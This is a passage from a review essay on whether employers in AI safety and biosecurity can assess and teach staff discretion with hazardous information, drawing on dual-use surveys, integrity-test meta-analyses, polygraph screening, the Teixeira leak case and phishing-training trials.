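The report warns against applying these shares to American life scientists in general, because people who worked with dangerous organisms may have been more likely to reply. If nobody else among the 10,000 had changed anything, the true share would be 2.6%. Even so, the number surprised people in the field. At a 2008 biosecurity meeting, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such steps.

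They may have guessed so low because most of this restraint, such as avoiding a conversation, happens before anyone submits a paper, so journals can't count it. Of the more than 16,000 manuscripts that the American Society for Microbiology's journals had screened for dual-use concerns, only four were modified, and two more went unpublished because their authors would not give full methods.

Some of this caution was poor judgment. Some respondents wrote that foreign students and researchers were a security threat, which the committee behind the survey found disturbing. A biologist who avoids colleagues because of their nationality may still share sensitive information with a careless colleague from their own country.

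Respondents supported personal responsibility much more than restrictions. While 82% wanted scientific societies to have codes of conduct for dual-use research, only 21% supported restricting publication of findings because of their dual-use potential, and the same share supported limits on discussing details privately. Many also seemed unsure what counts as dual-use research. Of the 82 whose work included a type of experiment that the American biosecurity board had identified for possible special review, 30% did not consider their research dual-use. Some may have been right, since not every experiment of these types is dangerous.

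In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked how often biologists think about such risks. They surveyed people at one American university in early 2022 and analysed answers from 127 who manipulate DNA or RNA in living things. To keep the survey short, they asked different groups about accidents, deliberate misuse, or the release of information that could help someone cause harm.

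In the group asked about information, 93% at least slightly agreed that considering this risk was unofficially their responsibility. But only 4 of the 22 students, postdocs and staff who answered considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should, compared with 4 of the 6 professors. The most common answer among the students, postdocs and staff was that they never considered it. Only 7% of participants had received training focused on the subject, compared with 70% for laboratory accidents.

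These numbers are small and come from a single university, and most participants worked with fairly harmless organisms, so many may have had little to worry about. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study, found the greatest awareness among scientists who worked with dangerous infectious agents and among some synthetic biologists. Still, the American participants fell short of a standard they had set themselves. If AI researchers are similar, an employer can't assume that someone who accepts responsibility for hazards will remember to look for them.

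### Whether experts see the same hazards

Two people who look for hazards in the same work may not find the same ones. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 synthetic biology students assessed four real projects using a version of the American government's framework. For some projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five possible levels. The experts also disagreed substantially about how to manage the risks.

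A range can exaggerate disagreement because a single unusual reviewer can widen it. Researchers therefore often use a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table shows what happens when two reviewers each flag the hazardous papers in a set of 100.

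| What they flag | Papers on which they agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ten each, five of them the same | 90% | 0.44 |
| One each, different papers | 98% | about −0.01 |
| One each, the same paper | 100% | 1 |

Two reviewers can agree on 98% of papers without agreeing on a single hazard, because most papers are harmless. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but it is unstable when hazards are rare, since one paper can move it from about 0 to 1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models as safety judges, therefore reports percentage agreement alongside kappa.

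Experts who grade an AI model's biology answers for danger face a similar task, and a study of AI answers about mental health suggests how difficult it may be. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate the same answers. Their agreement on the likelihood and severity of harm from an answer was close to zero on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. The usual advice is not to rely on data with an alpha below 0.67.

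On another measure, 16% of the variation in one expert's ratings of likely harm came from real differences between the answers. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised this to 37%. Reaching 80% would take about 21 such experts, according to the standard formula for averaging. A company that has two or three people grade a test may therefore get a result that depends mostly on whom it asked. Biologists might agree more, since whether a laboratory step would work is partly a question of fact.

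Experts also show low agreement when they aren't judging harm. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts answered multiple-choice questions about 24 papers on microbes and cancer, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.34. Each question had three experts, so one different answer had a large effect on the score.

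Some disagreement about hazards comes from disagreement about the wider threat. Someone who thinks an attack is unlikely will see less reason to withhold a method, however well they understand it. Boddie et al. (2015), in *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, found that specialists differed on how likely a biological attack was. In 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* (2024), experts generally agreed that AI creates new biological risks but differed on how large and immediate they are.

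Experts can also agree with one another and be wrong. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks in AI applications with a record of actual incidents. The kappa for agreement between the two was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be no better than chance. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, ranked first with the experts but twelfth in the incident record. This doesn't prove the experts wrong, because people may fail to report some attacks, and a risk can be serious before it has caused many incidents.

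Software can apply one standard to far more papers than people can. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used keywords and a language model to screen 52,000 biology preprints (papers posted before formal review). Such a program may be more consistent than a panel of experts, but someone still has to decide whether it flagged the right papers.

### Judging discretion without an agreed answer

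Suppose an employer tests candidates with five cases on which experts split two to one, as the American board did over Fouchier's flu paper. Candidates pass if they give the majority's answer at least four times. An expert whose opinions helped set those answers, and who has a two-thirds chance of siding with the majority on each case, would pass only about 46% of the time.

An employer who instead accepts any answer that a reasonable number of experts would give will rule out very little if experts rate the project at almost every level from safe to dangerous. As with the horsepox question suggested earlier, the employer can learn more from how candidates reach an answer, including what they think would change their minds.

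Many lapses don't involve a difficult judgment. No expert would defend discussing a named patient in a lift, or pasting one company's secrets into a rival's chatbot. An employer can mark answers about such cases right or wrong. It can do the same for questions about its own procedures, because a rule about who approves publication applies even when people disagree about whether a finding is dangerous. A candidate might reasonably think a virus paper is harmless, but posting it before the person responsible had decided would still be a mistake.

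## Whether discretion can be assessed before hiring

A candidate may answer every question about secrecy well and later tell a friend about an unreleased model. An employer therefore needs to know whether a selection method predicts how people handle sensitive information. Most of the evidence is about other outcomes, such as general misconduct or supervisors' ratings of job performance.

### Integrity tests

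Integrity tests are questionnaires meant to identify applicants who will steal or break rules at work. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) describes two kinds. Overt tests ask directly about attitudes to dishonesty, and some ask about past offences. Personality-based tests disguise their purpose and measure traits such as reliability and conscientiousness.

Researchers usually express how well a test works as a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between people's scores and what they later do. A coefficient of 0 means that the scores don't help predict behaviour, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, someone in the better half of the scores has a 50% chance of being in the better-behaved half of the staff when the coefficient is 0. The chance rises to 55% at 0.15, 60% at 0.32 and 63% at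 0.41.

The most favourable estimates for integrity tests come from Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) combined 665 validity coefficients from earlier research and estimated that the tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance with a validity of 0.41. In their 1992 report, they estimated a validity of 0.47 for predicting misconduct, though it varied a great deal between settings.

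Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, combined 104 studies that met stricter standards and got much lower figures, 0.15 for job performance and 0.32 for misconduct. The misconduct figure was 0.42 when people reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records and 0.11 when other people reported it.

Self-reports may make a test look better than it is, because a person who admits to faults on one questionnaire will probably admit to them on another. Employers' records may make it look worse, since employers don't catch everyone. Careless talk is especially hard to catch, so these records would be a poor measure of it.

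Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, disputed the lower estimates, objecting that the new analysis used only part of the available data and included scales that were not really integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, attributed its cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Test publishers have a financial interest in the outcome, and their studies had found a validity of 0.27 for job performance, compared with 0.12 in studies by others. Ones and her co-authors replied that this gap could have causes other than bias.

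In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 meta-analysis met their standards. Some of the studies they excluded reported suspiciously high coefficients, up to 0.80 in polygraph research. In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (2012), Sackett and Schmitt examined both analyses and concluded that neither side had documented its data well enough for anyone to determine why their results differed.

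An AI company couldn't use even the higher estimates to judge how well the tests predict leaks. The misconduct in the 1992 report included theft, absence, lateness, drug use and violence, and a test can predict these without predicting leaks. Ones and her co-authors also found that the tests predicted general disruptive behaviour better than theft alone. Leaking is another narrow kind of misconduct, so it may be just as hard to predict as theft. An honest person who talks too much could also score well on a test of attitudes to stealing.

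### Rare breaches and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when the behavior it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants would commit a serious breach if hired. A test catches 70% of them (14 people) and wrongly flags 15% of the other 980 (147 people). Only about 9% of the 161 people flagged would commit a breach, and the test misses six others who would.

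Research on integrity tests gives no reason to expect a test nearly this good. The next table compares it with weaker tests that also flag 161 people. The figures for the weaker tests assume that scores and the tendency to commit a breach follow bell curves, and that the 20 people are those with the strongest tendency.

| Test | How many of the 20 it catches | Chance that ten people hired from those who pass include at least one of the 20 |
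|---|---|---|
| Flagging people at random | About 3 | 18% |
| Validity of 0.15 | About 5 | 16% |
| Validity of 0.32 | About 8 | 13% |
| The test in the example | 14 | 7% |

A test can be useful even if most of the people it flags are innocent. With 1,000 applicants for ten jobs, an employer could reject all 161 people flagged and still have plenty of choice, though this would be unfair to the 147 who are innocent. Rejecting everyone flagged would be a bad policy if only five people in the country could do the job. A test with a validity of 0.15 barely lowers the risk in either case.

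The best-known example of this problem is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It involves a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph that is more accurate than the research supports. If examiners set the polygraph to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and about one in 200 of them is a spy. If they set it to limit false alarms, only 41 people fail, but eight spies pass.

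Polygraph questions are also less precise in staff screening than in a criminal investigation. An investigator's examiner can ask whether someone took a particular file home. An examiner who is screening staff has to ask broader questions, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may be unsure whether an old conversation counts. Nearly all the research the Council reviewed dealt with specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and the Council expected polygraphs to be less accurate in screening. It thought they might still deter some people and lead others to confess. This depends on people believing that the test works, and the same belief may lead an organisation to neglect its other security.

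The Council advised that agencies insisting on the polygraph should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories work on nuclear weapons, later cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, and an agency that tests only those in the most sensitive jobs can investigate each result properly.

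A follow-up test could also help. If the employer with 1,000 applicants gave the 161 a second test of the same quality, with errors unrelated to the first test's, it would flag about 32 people. About ten of them, or 31%, would be true cases, compared with 9% after the first test. But if the employer rejected only people who failed both tests, about ten of the 20 true cases would get through. The Council saw good theoretical reasons for combining methods this way but found no serious research on it.

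### Personality, past behaviour and hypothetical cases

Ones and her co-authors suspected that personality-based integrity tests mostly measure conscientiousness, a trait that includes being careful and dependable. A conscientious employee will probably label files and follow approval procedures. But being conscientious doesn't give them the knowledge to recognise a capability insight, and a very dutiful person might obey a manager who wants to hide a danger. Employers should be even more careful about inferring indiscretion from sociability, because talkative people can keep secrets.

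In a situational judgment test, candidates read about a problem at work and choose or rank possible responses. The problems could be ones that AI safety staff face, such as a former colleague asking how a test went. However, candidates can often guess which answer the employer wants, so the test may measure what they know rather than what they would do. It also needs an answer key, so it suits questions about clear rules better than cases on which experts disagree.

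In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a written guide. An interviewer might ask about a time when the candidate had to keep something from a friend, or thought a secret was hiding a problem. Candidates can describe what they did without revealing the secret, and the interviewer should ask them to. If a candidate then explains a former employer's unpublished training method, that is more direct evidence of how they handle confidential information than any opinion about secrecy. The interviewer should stop them, since the hiring employer has no right to the method.

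References can reveal what a candidate would leave out. General praise isn't much help, so the employer should ask a former manager whether the candidate ever shared something they shouldn't have, how the manager found out, and whether the candidate ever raised an unwelcome concern. Candidates choose referees who like them, and a former employer may say little for fear of a lawsuit. A manager may call someone untrustworthy for reporting a danger to the board. The employer could ask both a manager and a colleague what happened, instead of whether they trust the person.

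The best-known estimates of how well such methods work concern job performance. Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* describes a 2021 analysis by Sackett and colleagues, which found that earlier research had substantially overestimated the validity of many selection methods. Hudson Solutions' *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection* attributes the overestimates to common statistical corrections. A high older figure for interviews or personality tests therefore doesn't show that they can identify discreet people.

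### What a security clearance examines

Governments have long experience of deciding whom to trust with secrets. In the United States, officials apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which list discretion among the qualities to assess, along with honesty, reliability and judgment. The 13 guidelines cover matters such as debt, drinking and foreign ties. Officials consider a person's whole life, including favourable facts, and refuse clearance if any doubt remains.

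Guideline K, on handling protected information, is the guideline closest to discretion. It covers unauthorised disclosure, negligent handling and failure to follow security procedures, according to Berry Legal's *Handling Protected Information Under Guideline K*. It applies to company secrets and private data as well as classified documents, according to ClearanceJobs' *Handling Classified National Security Information*. Yet it came up in only three of about 462 initial decisions posted in 2021 by the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputes over clearances. One likely reason is that many applicants have never held protected information, so they could not have mishandled it. An AI company that hires recent graduates will have the same difficulty assessing their discretion.

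Guideline E, on personal conduct, lets officials consider how someone behaved in ordinary jobs. Betraying a client's confidence, releasing an employer's proprietary information or breaking a written promise to an employer can count against an applicant. Lying to investigators is especially serious. Officials can consider in the applicant's favour that an offence was minor or long ago, or that the applicant corrected a false statement before being confronted. If a problem is discovered after someone has a clearance, officials ask whether that person reported it voluntarily.

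The guideline on personal conduct could penalise a justified disclosure, because someone who gave a journalist evidence of a real danger may also have released proprietary information. Officials have to consider motive, but the rule for doubtful cases favours refusal. A private employer that adopted the criteria would need to state how it treats whistleblowing.

### Jack Teixeira's warning signs

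A clearance is based on what officials knew when they granted it, and colleagues may learn more from a person's later behaviour. Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, passed his background check for top secret information in June 2021. By about February 2022 he was posting classified information in a chat group on Discord, a social media platform. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

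The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions on which members of his unit noticed something wrong.

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was reading intelligence on top secret websites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was reading intelligence again and taking notes | Told him to shred the note, but never checked that he did, and ordered him to stop |
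| 25 October 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to use secret information in answering others | Ordered him to stop again |
| 30 January 2023 | He was reading intelligence again | Gave security officials a heavily watered-down account |

Three people who understood their duty to report these signs intentionally did not. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". The Inspector General concluded that a proper report could have shortened the leaks by several months. A report could not have prevented the earliest posts, which came before anyone noticed a sign. But Teixeira began posting photographs of documents only around January 2023, so a report in September or October might have prevented that.

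Teixeira's background check had turned up some negative information. It wasn't enough to deny him a clearance, but it could have justified closer monitoring, and nobody passed it on to his unit. Many of his colleagues believed that a clearance entitled its holder to read anything on the network. Teixeira needed access to the system to maintain it, but he didn't need to read the intelligence stored there. The unit even encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand the purpose of their work.

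The Air National Guard took action against 15 people after the investigation, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"…*. Teixeira's colleagues all worked in an intelligence unit, and their silence was also a failure of discretion.

One case can't show how often clearances fail, and the signs are easier to interpret now that everyone knows what he did. Most people who read more than they need to are probably just curious. But a security officer could have restricted his access while investigating. That would have done little harm even if he had been innocent, and it is much easier to justify than rejecting an applicant because of a test score.

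### Screening laboratory staff

Biologists have argued over whether to screen staff more closely or rely on the people who work beside them. The dispute grew out of the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2008 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent them. He died that year, before any trial. The case concerns deliberate violence, so it is only indirect evidence about people who share information.

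*Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013) criticises how American scientific bodies responded. A National Research Council panel and the national biosecurity board considered polygraphs, psychological tests, psychiatric records and other ways to detect dangerous insiders. They found too little evidence to justify most of these for unclassified research. They also worried about false accusations, privacy, cost and talented scientists leaving the field. They recommended a "culture of responsibility" instead, in which staff report their own and their colleagues' problems, and can temporarily give up access to dangerous organisms without punishment.

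Culp points out that the panels had little evidence for this approach either. He also doubts that scientists would leave, because staff at nuclear weapons and intelligence agencies widely accept very intrusive monitoring. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people who object to monitoring may never apply to those agencies.

His best evidence is a later review of Ivins' psychiatric records by six psychiatrists and three other experts. They found that Ivins had committed burglaries over some 20 years and told only his psychiatrists. Colleagues who watched him every day saw him as a harmless eccentric, and would have had trouble discovering what was in those records. The experts concluded that the army could have prevented the attacks by reading the records, which he had repeatedly authorised it to see.

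But if employers routinely read psychiatric records, some employees will stop telling psychiatrists the truth or avoid treatment. The records would then contain less of the information that made them useful in Ivins' case. The experts also knew the outcome when they reviewed his records. Other scientists may have similar records and never hurt anyone, and the experts could not count them.

Supervisors and peers can miss what someone hides, as they did with Ivins, or see a problem and not report it, as they did with Teixeira. An AI company has less reason than an anthrax laboratory to demand psychiatric records, because careless disclosure may have nothing to do with mental illness. But the company does need colleagues to report worrying behaviour, and they are more likely to do so if the report goes to someone outside their team and usually leads to a conversation or a temporary limit on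 access instead of dismissal.

### Trial periods with graded access

A work trial lets an employer watch what a person does. In the first weeks, the new employee might see only meeting notes and launch dates. If they handle these well, the employer could add unpublished test results, with a colleague checking anything they send out, and leave the most dangerous material until last. This limits the harm a bad hire can do, even if the trial doesn't reveal that the hire was bad.

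Serious lapses are too rare for a short trial to reveal many of them. Among careless people who each have a 20% chance of a serious lapse in a year, about 95% would finish a three-month trial without one. Supervisors can learn more from things that happen every week, such as whether the new employee asks before forwarding a document, accepts that some files are closed to them, and mentions small mistakes without prompting.

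People may also be more careful during a trial than after it. Teixeira's first known posts came more than seven months after officials approved his clearance, so a six-month trial would have ended before them. It therefore makes sense to continue some checks after the trial. Long trials can also put off good candidates, since few people will leave a secure job for one they might lose in three months.

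### A scenario interview

An interview can also test discretion with an invented case that contains nothing dangerous. The candidate plays a new employee at a fictional company that makes hotel locks. The interviewer hands over a page of company rules and three documents. One is a published list of customers, another is an unmarked repair log showing that one model of lock opens after a power cut, and the third is a memo about a new logo, marked "confidential". The interviewer then asks about each stage in turn.

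| Stage | What it tests | A good answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which documents need the most care? | Recognition | The log, especially together with the list, because a thief could work out which hotels to rob | Only the memo, because it has a label |
| A friend who manages one of the hotels asks whether the locks are safe | Judgment | Neither describes the flaw nor promises that the locks are safe, and asks the company to warn its customers | Explains the flaw over dinner, or tells the friend not to worry |
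| The manager wants to tell nobody until after a trade fair in two months | Escalation | Asks for the reason, then goes to the person named in the rules, and to an authority if that fails | Drops the matter, or posts the log online |
| The candidate has emailed the log to the wrong customer | Admitting a mistake | Reports it at once | Says nothing and hopes that nobody opens it |

Where the company's rules don't settle the answer, interviewers should score the candidate's reasons. Two interviewers could score each answer separately before comparing notes, which would show the employer whether the scores depend on the interviewer. The invented setting gives a biologist and a programmer the same starting knowledge, but it can't show whether either would recognise a hazard in their own field, so a specialist needs to ask a separate question about that.

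This interview is only an unvalidated sketch. It may reward people who speak well about secrecy and, like other tests of understanding, would probably miss a deliberate thief.

To validate the interview, an employer could give it to everyone it hires and later compare the scores with how each person handled information. It should hide the scores from managers, who might otherwise watch the low scorers more closely and catch more of their lapses. If 2% of new employees commit a serious breach, only about four in a group of 200 would do so, which is far too few to judge the interview by. The employer would have to count smaller lapses, such as sending a document without approval, and assume they are related to serious ones. It would also have to hire some people with low scores, since it can't learn how someone it rejected would have behaved. Until somebody does this, an employer could use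 the answers to decide what a new employee needs help with, but it shouldn't reject anyone on the score alone.

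## Whether discretion can be taught

Knowing what a new employee needs help with is useful only if training can provide that help. They may not know the rules, may fail to recognise a hazard that the rules don't mention, or may recognise it and still give way when a friend asks. For example, an evaluator at a conference dinner needs to know that test results are confidential, realise that a funny story about why a model failed contains a capability insight, and not tell it to an old colleague who wants to hear it.

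Researchers have mostly measured knowledge, because a quiz is cheap. The evidence on behaviour comes from hospitals, universities and companies outside AI safety.

### Courses in security and research ethics

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour by 1.02 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people. The effect on behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, which would put them ahead of about 64%, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true average effect could be zero. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, adds that only 33 of the studies measured behaviour, some of them through self-reports.

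Employers often measure only how many employees finished a course. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that this measures compliance with the training policy, not awareness. The review reports only limited confidence in training's long-term effects, because studies don't consistently check what people retain or whether organisations change.

Research ethics courses come closer to teaching discretion because they cover judgment as well as procedure. The main American science funders require them, but according to *How do researchers acquire and develop notions of research integrity?*, the evidence that they change behaviour is still "inconsistent and weak" after two decades. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009) combined 26 evaluations and found a modest overall effect. A later meta-analysis of 66 studies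 found sizable benefits that had grown over the previous decade. *A meta analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* found a minimal effect across 25 programmes for business students and staff.

These results are hard to reconcile because the courses have different aims and their evaluators use different measures, as *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* explains. Surveys of misconduct also conflict. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a study in Ethiopia, found no significant link between past ethics training and misconduct, but cites other surveys that did. Some scholars would judge the courses by awareness and decision-making instead of later behaviour. That is fair to teachers, who can't monitor all their students' later work, but an employer still needs to know how staff will behave.

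Dual-use education for life scientists has the same difficulty. Teachers have good material, including published case studies of the mousepox experiment, but a student who can discuss mousepox may not notice a hazard in their own results. The American university survey by Greene and colleagues can't show whether such teaching works, because only about nine participants had received any, too few to compare with the rest.

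### The e-mail warning trial

A hospital trial that involved no course had a much larger effect on behaviour. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 staff at a large American academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, monitoring software caught each of them opening the records of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to look up. That night, 219 of them received an e-mail saying that the hospital had identified the access, knew of no work-related reason for it, and considered unauthorised access a privacy violation. The other 225 received no e-mail.

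By the end of July, 4 of the 219 warned staff (2%) had committed another violation, compared with 90 of the 225 unwarned staff (40%). The unwarned staff committed 326 further violations, about a quarter of them within ten days of the first. The hospital waited until the trial was over to discipline everyone involved.

It isn't clear how the hospital chose whom to warn. The article's title describes the trial as nonrandomized, but the warned staff were "randomly selected" according to its methods section, and the trial is randomized according to the registry entry that Veeva reproduces. The methods section also contains an unrelated sentence about comparing hospitals' Medicaid costs. Culbertson is the chief executive of Protenus, which Decentrialz lists as the lead sponsor and which publicises the result on its website. These are reasons to want an independent repeat, but the gap between 2%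 and 40% is far too large to be due to chance, and a modest difference between the groups at the start would not explain it.

The trial provides less evidence about whether staff learned a general lesson. Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as before, as did all four in the warned group. The e-mail therefore mostly stopped people from going back to a record they had already opened, perhaps a relative's or a colleague's. Unwarned staff opened a different patient's record only 13 times and warned staff never did, but one person could have accounted for all 13.

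### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Phishing e-mails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake ones and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed a trial of this method among 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health. The organisation sent each person about one fake e-mail a month for eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned staff to a control group, who saw only an error message when they clicked, or to one of four groups, each of which saw a different kind of training page.

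On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The wording of the e-mail mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once.

Staff also had to take a security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. Most staff had taken the course at some point, so this comparison can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years. That is unlikely, though, because earlier studies found that knowledge from such training faded within one to five months.

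More than half of visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson were later about 19% less likely to click a phishing link than those who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues see some evidence that the lesson itself helped, since finishing a page of plain text brought no such benefit. But people chose whether to finish, so those who did may have clicked less because they were already more patient.

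### Why a warning may work when a course does not

The training pages at UC San Diego Health appeared immediately after a mistake, so good timing alone can't explain the hospital warning's success. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested other explanations at a Swiss company, where 4,554 employees each received three fake phishing e-mails. Some of those who entered a password saw a training page. Others got an e-mail the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The table covers people who had failed at least one test.

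| Response to a failure | Fell for two e-mails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning copied to the manager | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning contained no advice about spotting phishing, yet it worked at least as well as the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefit from the reminder rather than the lesson, which few of them read. Employees may also have wanted to avoid a second e-mail to their manager, and the experiment can't separate that motive from the effect of the reminder. The company also offered some staff a box of chocolates for reporting a fake e-mail, with no visible benefit.

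Other studies found that a lesson after a mistake can do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company showed a training page to half of its participants when they failed a test. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more fake e-mails, compared with 647 in the other half. Lain and colleagues later interviewed staff at the Swiss company they studied and found that some thought the training page meant the IT department had blocked a real attack.

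*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,341 university staff through 17 simulated phishing campaigns. People who had just clicked on a fake e-mail clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Much of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page also seemed to raise the chance of another click, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Hydari and colleagues suspect a mistake without consequences emboldens people. The effect largely disappeared when the page used an emotional or a simple, memorable message and told readers exactly how to report a suspicious e-mail.

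The hospital warning had two advantages over all this training. Staff who open a neighbour's medical record know what they are doing and can stop once they have a reason to, whereas someone who falls for a phishing e-mail doesn't realise they are making a choice. Staff also learned from the warning that the hospital could see them, while an annual course only teaches a rule they may already know and expect nobody to enforce.

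An AI company could copy the method for employees who open files unrelated to their projects, because its systems can record each access. The method would be much harder to apply to careless talk, which nobody detects. A warning can also fail to stop a determined person. Jack Teixeira's superiors twice ordered him to stop reading intelligence he didn't need, and he carried on.

### Resisting a request

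An evaluator whose friend asks about an unreleased model knows the information is secret, but may not want to seem rude. The closest experiments involve strangers asking for a favour. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, 31 people visited 118 employees and asked for their office keys. Among employees who had been warned about such tricks, 37% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others.

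The benefit of a warning may not last. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had students telephone 48 university researchers, claim that their computers were sending spam, and ask them to install a program. Of the 26 who had no warning, 12 complied. The others had received a leaflet and a card holder printed with a reminder. Of these, 1 of the 11 called a week later complied, compared with 6 of the 11 called after two weeks.

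With groups this small, a gap like the one between the first and second weeks would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The experimenters also counted anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet as unwarned, which may have made the leaflet look more effective than it was. Still, a warning that people forget in two weeks would be of little use to someone who must keep a secret for years.

The next table sorts these experiments by the ability they tested.

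| Experiment | Ability tested | Length of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Obeying a rule despite temptation | Up to seven months |
| Ho and colleagues | Recognising a deceptive e-mail | Eight months |
| Lain and colleagues | Recognising a deceptive e-mail | About six weeks |
| Hydari and colleagues | Recognising a deceptive e-mail | Almost four years |
| Bullée and colleagues | Resisting a stranger's request | Two weeks |

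None of these studies tested whether people can recognise hazardous information in their own work. Phishing is the nearest equivalent, but a phishing e-mail is definitely fake, while experts may disagree about whether a research finding is dangerous. It is also easier to refuse a request from a stranger than one from a friend.

### Reading lists, courses and mentors for newcomers

People entering AI safety or biosecurity can find several introductions to hazardous information. Nonlinear estimates that a reader can get through its summaries and most important readings in one to four hours and would then be aware of the main considerations. Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance for an introductory biosecurity course is more practical, since it suggests what to do when a conversation becomes worrying. Neither includes data on how readers later handled sensitive information. Research on security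 training gives reason to expect readers to learn the ideas, but much less reason to expect them to behave differently.

Mentoring could teach people to recognize sensitive information better than famous cases do, because a mentor can respond to a newcomer's own draft. 80,000 Hours advises working under supervision before taking on riskier projects, which allows time for this. But mentoring can leave even basic rules unclear, as it did for Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI.

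Organisers could test whether a course teaches recognition by giving students unfamiliar cases before the course, just after it and six months later. Experts disagree about how dangerous many findings are, so the organisers should score whether students notice a reason to ask someone, not whether they rate the danger correctly. They should also include plenty of harmless cases. If 4 of 20 cases need care, a student who flags all 20 gets a perfect score for catching hazards but would overwhelm a real adviser with questions.

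### Making less discretion necessary

In Marketplace's *Why cybersecurity training isn’t enough to stop phishing hacks* (2025), Ariana Mirian, who worked on the UC San Diego study, argues for systems that compensate for human error. *A Systematic Review of Residual Risk in Cybersecurity Awareness Training* supports her view. Across 26 studies, often more than 10% of people still fell for phishing after training.

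In the earlier example of 50 careful holders, halving the number of people with access cut the yearly chance of a leak from 39% to 22%. The phishing training at UC San Diego Health lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. If a course on discretion lowered each holder's risk of leaking by the same proportion, the yearly chance would fall only to about 37% under the same formula. A good course might do better, but it would have to halve each holder's risk to match the effect of halving the group.

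Labels help people who would otherwise not realise that something is private. In Salerno and Slepian's experiment, labels made people somewhat less likely to pass information on. A named adviser, such as Conjecture's coordinator or the proposed biosecurity hotline, helps when there is no label, because staff need only notice that they are unsure, which is easier than judging the danger themselves.

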